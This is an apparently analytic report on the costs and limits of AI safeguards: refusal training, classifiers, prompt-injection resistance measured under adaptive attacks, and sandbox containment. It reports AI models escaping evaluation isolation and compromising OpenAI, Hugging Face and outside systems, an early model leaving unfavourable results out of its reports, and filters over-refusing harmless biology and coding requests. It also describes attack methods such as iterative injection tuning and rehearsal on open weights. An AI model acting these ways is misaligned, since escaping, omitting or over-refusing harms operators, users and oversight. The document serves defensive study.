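Developers can also update a filter faster than they can retrain a large model. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier, trained in about two weeks, blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Retraining the main model would have risked changing its behaviour on other tasks.

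The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. Such filters often block requests that are probably innocent in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions, and later acknowledged that many users found them too broad. The safeguards made it harder for outside evaluators to measure the model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that a flagged request sent through Anthropic's API came back as a refusal, so evaluators had to decide whether to score it as a failure or pass it to the older model.

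Biology users were affected most, because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution and retraining the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Most ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results now get through, but researchers in virology or drug design still need vetted access.

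Refusals have the same kind of drawback. Suppose a million requests touch on sensitive subjects and 1% of them are harmful. At the rates in the September card, adding claude.ai's instructions would prevent 486 harmful answers and cause about 3,400 mistaken refusals, or about seven for each harmful answer prevented. That ratio is easy to justify if the subject is biological weapons, but harder if the mistaken refusals go to people asking about medication or an eating disorder.

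A model that refused more precisely might let the developer narrow the filter's safety margin, much as a robust agent allows a less sensitive monitor. This looks possible because the model alone refused none of the harmless requests in the tests. But narrowing the margin would help only if the model reliably refused the harmful requests that the filter then let through, and the Firefox result suggests that it would not do so for dual-use work.

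### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer can't enforce its filters on that copy, because whoever runs it decides whether to use a filter. The developer also has no account to monitor or ban. In the formula, *m* is 1, and refusal training is the only one of these protections that is part of the model itself.

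Users can train the refusals away. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this to Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with one graphics processor and less than $200, as they report in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. Afterwards the model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two benchmarks. Larger models cost more to retrain, but one person can retrain a model and post it for everyone else.

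The open-weight case is therefore a weak argument for refusal training, though at first it looks like the best one. Refusals do almost nothing to stop someone who is willing to spend a few hundred dollars removing them, or to download a copy from which another user has already removed them. They still stop people who ask on impulse, and they protect the public when a business offers the original model through its own website.

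Injection resistance holds up much better when weights are published. If the office company runs its assistant on downloaded weights, it controls the weights and is also the victim of the attack, so it doesn't want to remove the training. The supplier who sends the poisoned email can't alter the company's copy, but he can test emails on his own copy until he finds one that works.

Open models also affect how much harm a closed model's safeguards prevent, because blocking an answer does little good if the attacker can get it elsewhere. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer that publishes weights. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks accounts for this. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could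 find it, would rate as severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Developers can also train open models on a closed model's answers. Anthropic uses a classifier to detect distillation, in which a competitor trains a new model on Claude's answers, partly because the competitor could release that model without safeguards. As open models catch up on a topic, a closed model's refusals and filters on that topic prevent less harm. Injection resistance is still as valuable, because an attacker who hides instructions in an email wants the employee's access, which no other model can supply.

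## How far training lowers the rate of compromise, and what it costs

An attacker who wants the employee's access can adjust an email until it works, so injection resistance is worth training for only if it holds up against attackers who adapt. The 5% and 0.5% rates used for the office assistant were invented. Most published rates were measured with attacks collected before the defence existed, so they don't show how well it resists attacks adapted to it.

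### Why fixed tests mislead

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used the tuned attacks mentioned earlier to beat most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time. The original papers for most of those defences had reported attack success near zero. For each defence, the team chose the kind of attack it thought most likely to work. The attacker, whether a program or a person, proposed a text, saw how the defended model responded, revised the text and tried again. Two defences that rely on carefully worded prompts let through about 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. The team also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who found a successful attack for every scenario they were given.

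Defences trained into the model did no better. Narisetty and colleagues list Meta-SecAlign among the twelve, with an attack success rate of 96%. The same method was used to train the model that let through only 4.8% of attacks in the Progent tests, which used AgentDojo's standard set.

Developers can tune a defence until it stops every attack on a fixed list, so a good score partly reflects how well the defence fits the list. The listed attacks worked against older models, and newer models may have learned to recognise that sort of text. As Narisetty and colleagues put it, people read the results as resistance to attackers, when the tests measured resistance to a known set of attacks.

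An adaptive test can also go out of date. Gray Swan trains an automated attacker called Shade on 40 coding scenarios using older Claude models, then runs it against newer models with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports that 0.3% of Shade's attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, with at least one success in seven scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. This version succeeded in 19.5% of attempts against the same model and scenarios, with at least one success in 36 of the 40. Anthropic calls this a stress test because the attacker had been trained on the same scenarios used to score it.

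Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on the attacker's computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. A defence counts as broken even if it fails only after an attacker runs a cluster of graphics processors for a day. That standard is right for anyone who needs a guarantee, but a company that already has containment needs to know how much harder a robust model makes the attack. Measuring that requires success rates at different numbers of attempts.

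### What current models score

The best-known figures of this kind are for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Narisetty and colleagues attribute these figures to coding tests, but Anthropic's system card for the model gives much lower rates for coding, at 0.3% to 0.7% after one attempt and 10% to 17.5% after 200. The figures fit Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which the card says uses 1, 10 and 100 attempts. ART reuses attacks that skilled people wrote during a public contest and that worked on several models.

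Anthropic's much lower figures given earlier, about 0.1% on one attempt and 5–6% after 100, are for the later Opus 4.7 on the same benchmark. Some of this improvement may come from comparing different versions of the benchmark. The Opus 4.5 card describes one version of ART with only planted instructions and another that adds jailbreaks and other direct attacks. Attacks succeeded more often against every model in the second version. The Decoder doesn't specify which version its figures come from.

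Anthropic has since dropped ART because its models scored too well for the test to show differences between them. It now uses the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, also from Gray Swan. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts, from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 5 (July 2026) and Fable 5.1 (September 2026).

| Model | Test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
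|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | – | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | – | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | September | – | – | 9.2% |

In the September test, attacks on most other companies' models succeeded within 15 attempts between 24% and 53% of the time. Anthropic published these comparisons, and its own models do well in them, but Gray Swan ran the test, and the card leaves out models that contestants had attacked directly, because attacks written for a model tend to work best on it.

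Opus 5 appears twice, and its rate of compromise within 15 attempts more than doubled in the two months between tests. Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks in that time. The September test also included the answers that Opus 4.8 gives to flagged requests.

That handover can matter a great deal. In the September coding test with the original Shade, 9.3% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, but the cybersecurity classifier, a filter meant to prevent misuse, had passed 95% of the requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was easier to hijack through the poisoned files. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Those requests were not a random sample, because the classifier determined which ones Fable 5.1 saw, so Fable 5.1 might not have resisted all of the other attacks either. But customers get both models and the classifier together, so 9.3% is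 the relevant figure for anyone using the product without further safeguards.

Rates also vary with the kind of work. VentureBeat reports that attackers never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Fable 5.1 shows a similar pattern on the IPI benchmark, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time in screen-based work, 0.3% in coding and never in tasks that use ordinary tool calls. The office assistant uses ordinary tool calls, so its owner would overestimate the risk by relying on the average rate. That rate would also lead the owner of a screen-based agent to underestimate the risk.

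### What repeated attempts reveal

The earlier formula for the chance of at least one escape also applies to repeated attempts. If each of *k* attempts succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. At Opus 4.5's single-attempt rate of 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.1%, it predicts 38% after 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20%.

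The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that 63% of the scenarios are vulnerable, that each attempt on those succeeds 7.5% of the time, and that attacks on the other 37% never succeed. The average single-attempt rate is then 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%, and the expected rate of compromise is 34% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. These figures match all three measurements almost exactly, although three measurements are too few to rule out a more gradual spread between easy and hard scenarios.

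In the July card, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded unevenly across tasks. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 screen-based tasks, and 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All 15 were on the same task, where the success rate was therefore 7.5%.

An average rate can therefore be very misleading about a particular company's risk. An attacker needs about 13 attempts on average if the office assistant's work resembles the one weak task, but even hundreds of attempts may fail if it resembles the others. A company can find out which applies by having testers attack its assistant on the tasks it actually does. If one task is weak, the company may be able to stop using the assistant for it instead of paying for a better model.

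### What human attackers achieved

The largest public test with human attackers is a three-week competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The organisers included Gray Swan, several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. They wrote 41 scenarios in which an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a screen. In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email, and tried to make the agent take a specific harmful action.

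The agent also had to hide what it had done. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary. A program checked whether the agent took the action, and in most scenarios a language model judged whether the agent's final answer revealed anything about it.

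The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded in all 37 scenarios scored for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 13 for Opus 4.5. These models are now old, and the attackers had more information than they usually would in practice, including the conversation so far and the exact action to aim for. However, an attack that worked but left a trace in the model's answer usually didn't count as a success.

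Successes against each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. Attackers kept finding attacks that worked, even against the strongest models, so no model became safe after the first few thousand attempts. They also didn't find a trick that made Opus 4.5 easy to compromise. One success against it took about 200 attempts on average, compared with 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues then took attacks that had succeeded on one model and tried them on the others. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A robust model therefore protects its owner from reused attacks, which take the least effort. A company with a weak model is exposed to attacks that people developed against almost any other model.

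### What automated attackers achieved

By the autumn of 2026, attacks from Gray Swan's competitions succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked whether that meant prompt injection was solved. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker tries to make an agent call a tool unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record a particular blood pressure and heart rate. An attack counts as successful only if the agent calls the tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended details.

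The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent can test up to 20 texts on the target, so the group has 320 queries per scenario. The agents share notes and can see which texts have come closest to succeeding. The table shows in how many of the 100 scenarios the attack succeeded when Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model in the study, was used as the attacker.

| Target | Broken within 150 queries | Broken within 320 queries |
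|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97 | 99 |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | 99 | 99 |

The attacker's ability made a large difference. When earlier Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, they broke at most about one scenario in 100 within 150 queries. A company that tested it with those attackers would have judged it almost unbreakable, but Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon also gave attackers a better model to attack it with.

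These rates probably overstate the danger to the office assistant. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions to separate a model's tendency to follow planted text from its ability to recognise danger. A model that would log a false heart rate might still refuse to send sales figures to a stranger. They also switched off the defences Google runs outside the model. In a smaller test on AgentDojo with those defences on, a version of the attacker using GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with 25 queries each. But they point out that an attacker could combine several harmless-looking actions into a harmful one.

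### How much of the advantage survives

Three pairs of models show what happens to a robust model's advantage as attackers get more attempts.

| More robust and less robust model | Success with fewer attempts | Success with more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI benchmark | 0.2% and 3.1% (1 attempt) | 2.0% and 20.0% (15 attempts) |
| Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Shade coding test | 0.3% and 17.7% (1 attempt) | 10.0% and 70.0% (200 attempts) |
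| Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, agent swarm | 13% and 66% (150 queries) | 34% and 90% (320 queries) |

In each pair, the ratio between the two models' compromise rates shrinks as the number of attempts rises, but the gap in percentage points grows. Sonnet 4.5's rate was 59 times Opus 4.5's after one attempt and seven times after 200, while the gap grew from 17 to 60 points. The saving in the loss formula depends on the difference *q*₁ − *q*₂, so repeated attempts can make a robust model more valuable even though the ratio falls.

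This can't continue forever. Suppose 1,000 attackers a year target the office company's assistants, and each makes up to *k* independent attempts, stopping at the first success. As before, 5% of attempts work against the weaker model and 0.5% against the robust one, and a contained compromise costs $550.

| Attempts per attacker | Succeed against weaker model | Succeed against robust model | Yearly saving |
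|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | $25,000 |
| 10 | 40% | 5% | $194,000 |
| 50 | 92% | 22% | $386,000 |
| 500 | 100% | 92% | $45,000 |

The saving peaks at about 50 attempts and then falls, because attackers who make 500 succeed with or without the training. Robustness is therefore worth most against moderately persistent attackers. It does little against someone willing to make hundreds of attempts on one company, unless attacks on some of the assistant's tasks fail however often they are repeated, as in the uneven results above.

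### Robustness as a price on attackers

More attempts cost the attacker time and computing, and they also bring a risk of exposure. Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than real attacks partly because repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. Suppose that each failed attempt gets the attacker noticed and blocked with probability *d*. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

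*q* / [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *d*]

If the chance *d* of noticing a failed attempt is 10%, the attacker compromises the weaker model 34% of the time and the robust one 5% of the time. If *d* is 1%, the figures are 84% and 33%. If nobody ever notices failed attempts, a patient attacker eventually compromises both models, and robustness only delays this. An assistant that reports the planted instructions it ignores is therefore more useful than one that ignores them silently, provided that somebody acts on the reports.

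Attackers can avoid this risk by rehearsing in private, on their own copy of an open-weight model or through paid access to a closed one, and sending the company only the email that worked. Rehearsal is cheap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, a rehearsal that reads 5,000 tokens and writes 500 costs six cents, and 320 of them cost about $19, not counting the cost of the model that writes the attacks.

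Whether a $19 cost deters an attacker depends on how much an escape is worth and how often the attack can be reused. If an escape is worth $10,000 to the attacker and containment lets through one compromise in 10,000, each compromise is worth a dollar on average. Spending $19 on one such target would lose money, but the attacker can send the same email to thousands of inboxes, and 20 compromised assistants would cover the cost.

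Rehearsing an attack works less well when the attacker doesn't know the target's set-up, because a text tuned to one set of instructions, tools and filters may fail on another. A company that has built its own assistant therefore has an advantage over one that uses a popular product unmodified, which anyone can buy and practise on. The developer of a closed model can also look for and ban accounts that send hundreds of slightly different injections.

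### Does the training make agents worse at their jobs?

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, argue that training against injections can leave an agent unable to do its job. They gave 97 AgentDojo tasks to small open models with and without this training. Before reading any outside text, the undefended models produced a usable first action about 97% of the time. Models trained with two published methods, StruQ and SecAlign, did so 23% to 54% of the time. Some refused to use their tools, and others wrote commands that the surrounding program couldn't read. The program retried after each failure, so the agents got stuck in loops. With SecAlign, a Mistral model ran out of steps on 99% of the tasks, compared with 50% before training.

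The damage to useful work is hard to measure. In every row of Li and Zhao's results, the completion rate and the rate of running out of steps sum to 100%, so "completed" seems to mean only that the agent stopped in time. One StruQ model completed 80% of its tasks by this measure, even though 77% of its first actions were unusable.

A version of SecAlign that Meta trained itself took a usable first action 95% of the time and completed 86% of the tasks, one percentage point less than the undefended model. The comparison is slightly uneven because Meta started from a newer version of Llama. Still, the two versions of the same basic method gave such different results that much of the damage probably came from how the training was carried out. Training a model on single exchanges without tools may make it handle tools badly.

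Li and Zhao found another possible drawback when they tested models on 289 difficult attacks, including harmful requests presented as fiction and instructions in code. The undefended Llama 3 refused 83% of them, while the SecAlign version refused only 27%. Meta's version refused 68%, compared with 80% for its starting model. Many of these attacks look more like jailbreaks than injections, so the training wasn't designed to stop them, but a buyer would want to know if better injection resistance came with weaker refusals.

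Larger models show little sign of such a tradeoff. Shade's success rate in Anthropic's July coding test was 7% against Opus 4.8 and 0.6% against Opus 5, yet both models completed 99.8% of a set of legitimate security tasks that an overcautious model might have refused. Of the four models in the coding test, Sonnet 5 was the hardest to hijack and completed the fewest legitimate tasks, at 92%, but it reached 97% in September, after Anthropic had updated the test. Across the 13 models in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, those that did better on hard science questions were slightly less vulnerable, though the link was weak enough to be chance. Models from the same developer tended to be similarly vulnerable, which suggests that training methods matter more than general ability.

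None of these comparisons isolates the effect of injection training, because the models differ in many other ways. The comparisons suggest that a robust model probably doesn't have to be incompetent, but the training could still lower performance by a few percentage points.

This training also appears to have made early versions of Opus 4.5 leave things out when reporting to the user, which happened twice in simulated tests. Once the model misreported unfavourable search results about Anthropic's safety work, and once it failed to mention a note explaining how to steal model weights. After examining the training data and the model's internal workings, Anthropic concluded that its measures against prompt injection were the best explanation. A similar habit could lead the office assistant to leave a suspicious but genuine email out of the morning summary.

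### Paying again as attacks change

The training also has to be repeated. In December 2025 OpenAI released a newly trained version of its browser agent because its automated attacker had found a new class of successful injections. Some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in the company's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. OpenAI expects to stay ahead of outside attackers partly because only its own attacker can read the agent's private reasoning. Kurakin and colleagues measured a similar advantage. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, seeing the target's reasoning raised the number of scenarios it broke within 150 queries from 27 to 39 against another copy of itself, and from zero to eight against Gemini 4 Argon.

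The price of access to a closed model includes this retraining. A company that runs a downloaded model has to retrain it or wait for the next release, and meanwhile attackers can use each new model to write better attacks on it.

A newer model isn't always more robust. In Anthropic's July browser test, with safeguards off, attacks succeeded in 0.9% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5. A company choosing between the two on general ability alone could have raised its compromise rate thirtyfold. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against either model.

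## How reliable the assumed containment is

Developers publish compromise rates for each new model, but hardly any comparable figures exist for the escape rate *c*. The two rates in the office example, 1% and 0.01%, were made up, and choosing one over the other changes the robust model's value more than fourfold. The real evidence is a few incidents, developers' accounts of what went wrong in their own products, and tests of individual defences.

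Containment can fail because an attacker breaks the mechanism, because the policy allows a harmful action, or because people loosen a good policy that gets in the way of their work. If these failures are rare and independent, their rates roughly add up to *c*. Suppose one compromise in 10,000 breaks the office assistant's sandbox and one in 100 escapes by a route the policy allows. At 500 compromises a year, broken sandboxes would cost the company $10,000 and permitted routes $1 million, so a better sandbox would save it very little.

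### Bugs in the sandbox

Anthropic concludes from two years of agent products that the weakest layer is usually the one a company builds itself. The widely used parts of its containment held up. These were the hypervisor, which runs virtual machines, and gVisor and seccomp, which restrict a program's access to the operating system. Engineers had hardened them against well-funded attackers long before AI agents existed.

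Anthropic's own code did less well. Outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code from a project folder run before the program asked the user whether to trust the folder. A developer reviewing a stranger's project could run the stranger's code just by starting Claude Code there. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the program wait for the user's answer before reading the folder's settings.

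Containment that has long resisted human attackers may not hold against a model that is good at hacking. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that a model specialised for cybersecurity escaped from an ordinary virtual machine but not from Firecracker, a system designed to expose as little code as possible to attack. The tester had asked the model to escape and let it work for hours, a much harder test than most poisoned emails would pose. But he thinks Firecracker might have failed with more time. He recommends installing security fixes quickly, limiting how long an agent can run, and starting each session in a clean environment.

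The escape rate therefore depends partly on which model is inside the sandbox. A company that upgrades its model may both lower *q* and raise *c*. If attackers compromise the new model a tenth as often, but a compromised copy breaks the sandbox ten times as often, the number of broken sandboxes stays the same.

### Leaks through permitted routes

An outside researcher reported a case to Anthropic in which data left Cowork even though the sandbox worked as designed. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so its network controls allowed that destination. A malicious file in the user's folder caused Claude to send other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy that Anthropic had written to inspect outgoing traffic checked only the destination, so it let the files through. It now also checks that each request belongs to the user's own session.

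Anthropic now treats each entry on its list of approved destinations as permission to do everything that the destination offers. It used to think of the list as a filter. The office company could easily make the same mistake with a file-sharing service. If the assistant may upload files there and anyone can open an account, an attacker can receive the sales figures without the assistant contacting an unapproved address.

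The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a similar gap in an agent that handled gym reservations. The agent's permissions specified which service it could call, but not whose reservations it could act on. A sandbox can restrict which services an agent calls, but limiting whose reservations it acts on requires a rule that ties each action to a particular person and purpose.

A policy can also become too loose without anyone editing it. Anthropic points out that a company can inspect a tool installed on its own computers and lock its version, but a tool hosted elsewhere can change after the company has approved it.

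Shared services are another permitted route. Willison (2026) quotes Matthew Green's warning that agents in separate sandboxes can pass instructions to one another through email or shared documents. The office company's team folder would allow this. Even if no assistant can leave its own sandbox, a poisoned note that one writes there can reach every colleague's assistant, and they all have the same weaknesses.

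Any attacker who knows about a permitted route can use it, as with the `ping` command in Claude Code. The average escape rate might be 1% while most attackers don't know about the route, then rise towards 100% once someone publishes it.

### Rules that people loosen

Anthropic loosened Cowork's isolation for practical reasons. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model outside the virtual machine and left code execution inside. It also moved out the locally installed programs that connect Claude to other software, partly because some of them had to reach databases on the user's computer.

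Anthropic says that moving the agent out of the virtual machine had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks Claude's code can reach. That seems reasonable, but an estimate of *c* for the first version wouldn't automatically apply to the second. The connecting programs are now like any other software on the computer, and administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

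Companies have more reason to loosen a policy that stops the agent from finishing its work. When Narisetty and colleagues re-ran Progent, the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A manager who sees those results might exempt a few busy teams from the policy.

Even a small exemption from monitoring can account for most escapes. Suppose staff switch the monitor off in 2% of sessions, attackers compromise those sessions as often as the rest, and every compromise there escapes. Then *c* can't fall below 2%, however good the monitor is in the other 98%. With the weaker model, the office company would suffer at least ten escapes a year, at a cost of $2 million. Users who approve nearly every prompt also put a lower limit on *c*.

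### Progent against an attack designed for it

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested whether Progent would hold up better than the trained defences that adaptive attacks had beaten. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent and averaged the results over three runs. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%.

Another attack targeted Progent's weakest point, the language model that drafts changes to the policy. It described the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised, to try to get the model to allow it. These attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard ones.

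This is encouraging, but an adaptive attack that succeeds less often than the attack it replaces is probably a poor one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey. The results also varied by application. The success rate rose from 1.9% to 3.7% in the banking tasks, an increase they consider too small to count as a real bypass, and fell from 10.8% to 4.2% in the Slack tasks.

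The test had other limits, which they acknowledge. It covered one defence and one hand-written template on a small set of tasks. These included the email and calendar tasks, where no attack had worked even without Progent. Nobody tried an attack that a computer had optimised against the system, or one that used only actions the policy already allowed. Progent's developers got similar results, roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, from their own adaptive attacks on a stronger model. LaunchSafe, which re-ran the test, builds security tools based on this kind of enforcement, so it had no commercial reason to want Progent to fail.

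Dividing the attack success rate with Progent by the rate without it gives a rough escape rate for this one defence. That rate is 16% for the standard attacks, 10% for the adapted attack and 2.5% in the original tests with GPT-4o. All three are far above 0.27%, the level below which contained compromises cause most of the office company's loss. The robust model would save the company about $14.6 million a year if *c* were 16%, and about $2.5 million if it were 2.5%.

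These figures probably overstate the escape rate of a complete system, because a company would normally put other limits around Progent and some of the benchmark's attacks, such as deleting an email, do their damage inside the boundary. But the figures are the nearest thing to a measurement of *c* for a published defence, and they don't support a rate as low as 0.01%.

### Why INFUSE found no gain from system-level defences

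A benchmark from October 2026 seems to reverse the usual advice to rely on containment. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up software, and planted instructions in the files and program output that the agents would read. The agents worked in a shell, the text interface to an operating system.

Nguyen and colleagues tested versions of Progent and CaMeL on 200 combinations of task and attack for each of five models. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

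| Agent's model | No defence | CaMeL-style | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

Neither defence clearly reduced attack success for any model. The only clear change was an increase for Sonnet 4.6 with Progent, which is hard to interpret because a spending limit cut short that model's runs in the main test. Progent also made the agents much less useful. GPT-4o-mini completed 54% of its tasks without a defence and 17% with Progent.

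Meta-SecAlign, which builds its protection into the model's weights, did much better. It reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 29.6% to 7.8% for a 70-billion-parameter one.

The result is weaker evidence about the original Progent and CaMeL than it seems. Progent's rules cover named tools and their arguments, but INFUSE's agents have a single tool that accepts any command, so Nguyen and colleagues had to split each command into parts and compare them with a list of permitted operations. Their version of CaMeL blocked commands using a fixed policy based on the user's request, but it left out the interpreter and the quarantined model, which are CaMeL's main protection against planted instructions. Nguyen and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to these adaptations.

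The choice of attacks also put containment at a disadvantage. None of the 20 attacks in this comparison was an attempt to steal data, which is what network controls and information-flow rules are best at stopping. Several made small changes to project files, such as lowering a version number. An agent whose job includes editing those files will usually have permission to make such changes.

The scoring is also a problem. A language model read the record of each run and counted the attack as successful if the planted text had influenced what the agent decided or did, so an agent that tried to obey the attacker but was blocked could still count as compromised. The score is therefore closer to *q* than to *q* × *c*, and a training method that lowers *q* will look better on it than a monitor that lowers *c*. The language model also missed 24 of 60 compromises in a sample that people labelled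 separately.

INFUSE is still useful evidence about a common way of deploying agents, since many coding agents have a general-purpose shell. The comparison suggests that a company can't adapt a policy designed for named tools to a shell and expect the published results. Meta-SecAlign needed no such adaptation, but its gain was against fixed attacks, and the same defence had already done badly against adaptive ones.

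### What the Hugging Face incident shows about robustness

In July 2026, OpenAI models running cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards got past the isolation around the tests. With no outside attacker directing them, they gained unauthorised access to some of OpenAI's research systems and to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

This single incident can't show how much the removal of the models' robustness, their unusual capability and the gaps in the isolation each contributed to the containment failure. It also isn't direct evidence about resistance to prompt injection, because nobody had planted instructions that the models should have ignored.

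One reading is that containment had depended on the model's own restraint. A sandbox with an undiscovered flaw works well as long as the model inside doesn't look for the flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test, built after the incident, of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the same evaluation. This tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual standing instructions and surrounding software. If something similar held for the office assistant, a sandbox that failed in 1% of compromises with an unrestrained model would fail in fewer than 0.01% with a restrained one, and the company would credit the sandbox with reliability that came mostly from the model.

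OpenAI's comparison changed both the model's instructions and the software around it, so it doesn't measure what training contributed. In the incident, some agents recognised that the others were doing something wrong and refused to take part, but the rest carried on.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* offers the other reading, that the isolation was incomplete and engineers can repair it. The controls didn't cover every route out, and the agents had more access than their tasks required. On this view, the principles were sound but poorly implemented. The paper concedes that complete isolation is hard to build when it depends on large, general-purpose services, and that writing a policy that blocks harm but allows legitimate work is still an open problem. OpenAI has since added controls meant to prevent a single compromised component from giving access to the internet or other internal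 networks.

Both readings can be true, because *c* falls when flaws are repaired and also when the model doesn't look for them. The incident most clearly shows that a company can be too confident in its estimate of *c*. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before the evaluations, so its engineers could reasonably have put the escape rate close to zero. Any company's estimate should allow for a similar error.

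People also had chances to stop the models earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Outsiders can check only part of this history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13.

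Anthropic then searched for similar cases among 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. The models did not have to break out of a sandbox because their internet connection was already open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. As at OpenAI, the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this as a deliberate choice for the evaluations.

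*c* can't be calculated from the three incidents in 141,006 runs, because it is a share of compromises and nobody knows in how many of those runs the model tried to do anything it shouldn't. The escape rate would be 0.002% if the model tried in every run, but 30% if it tried in only ten.

### Why a small escape rate is hard to measure

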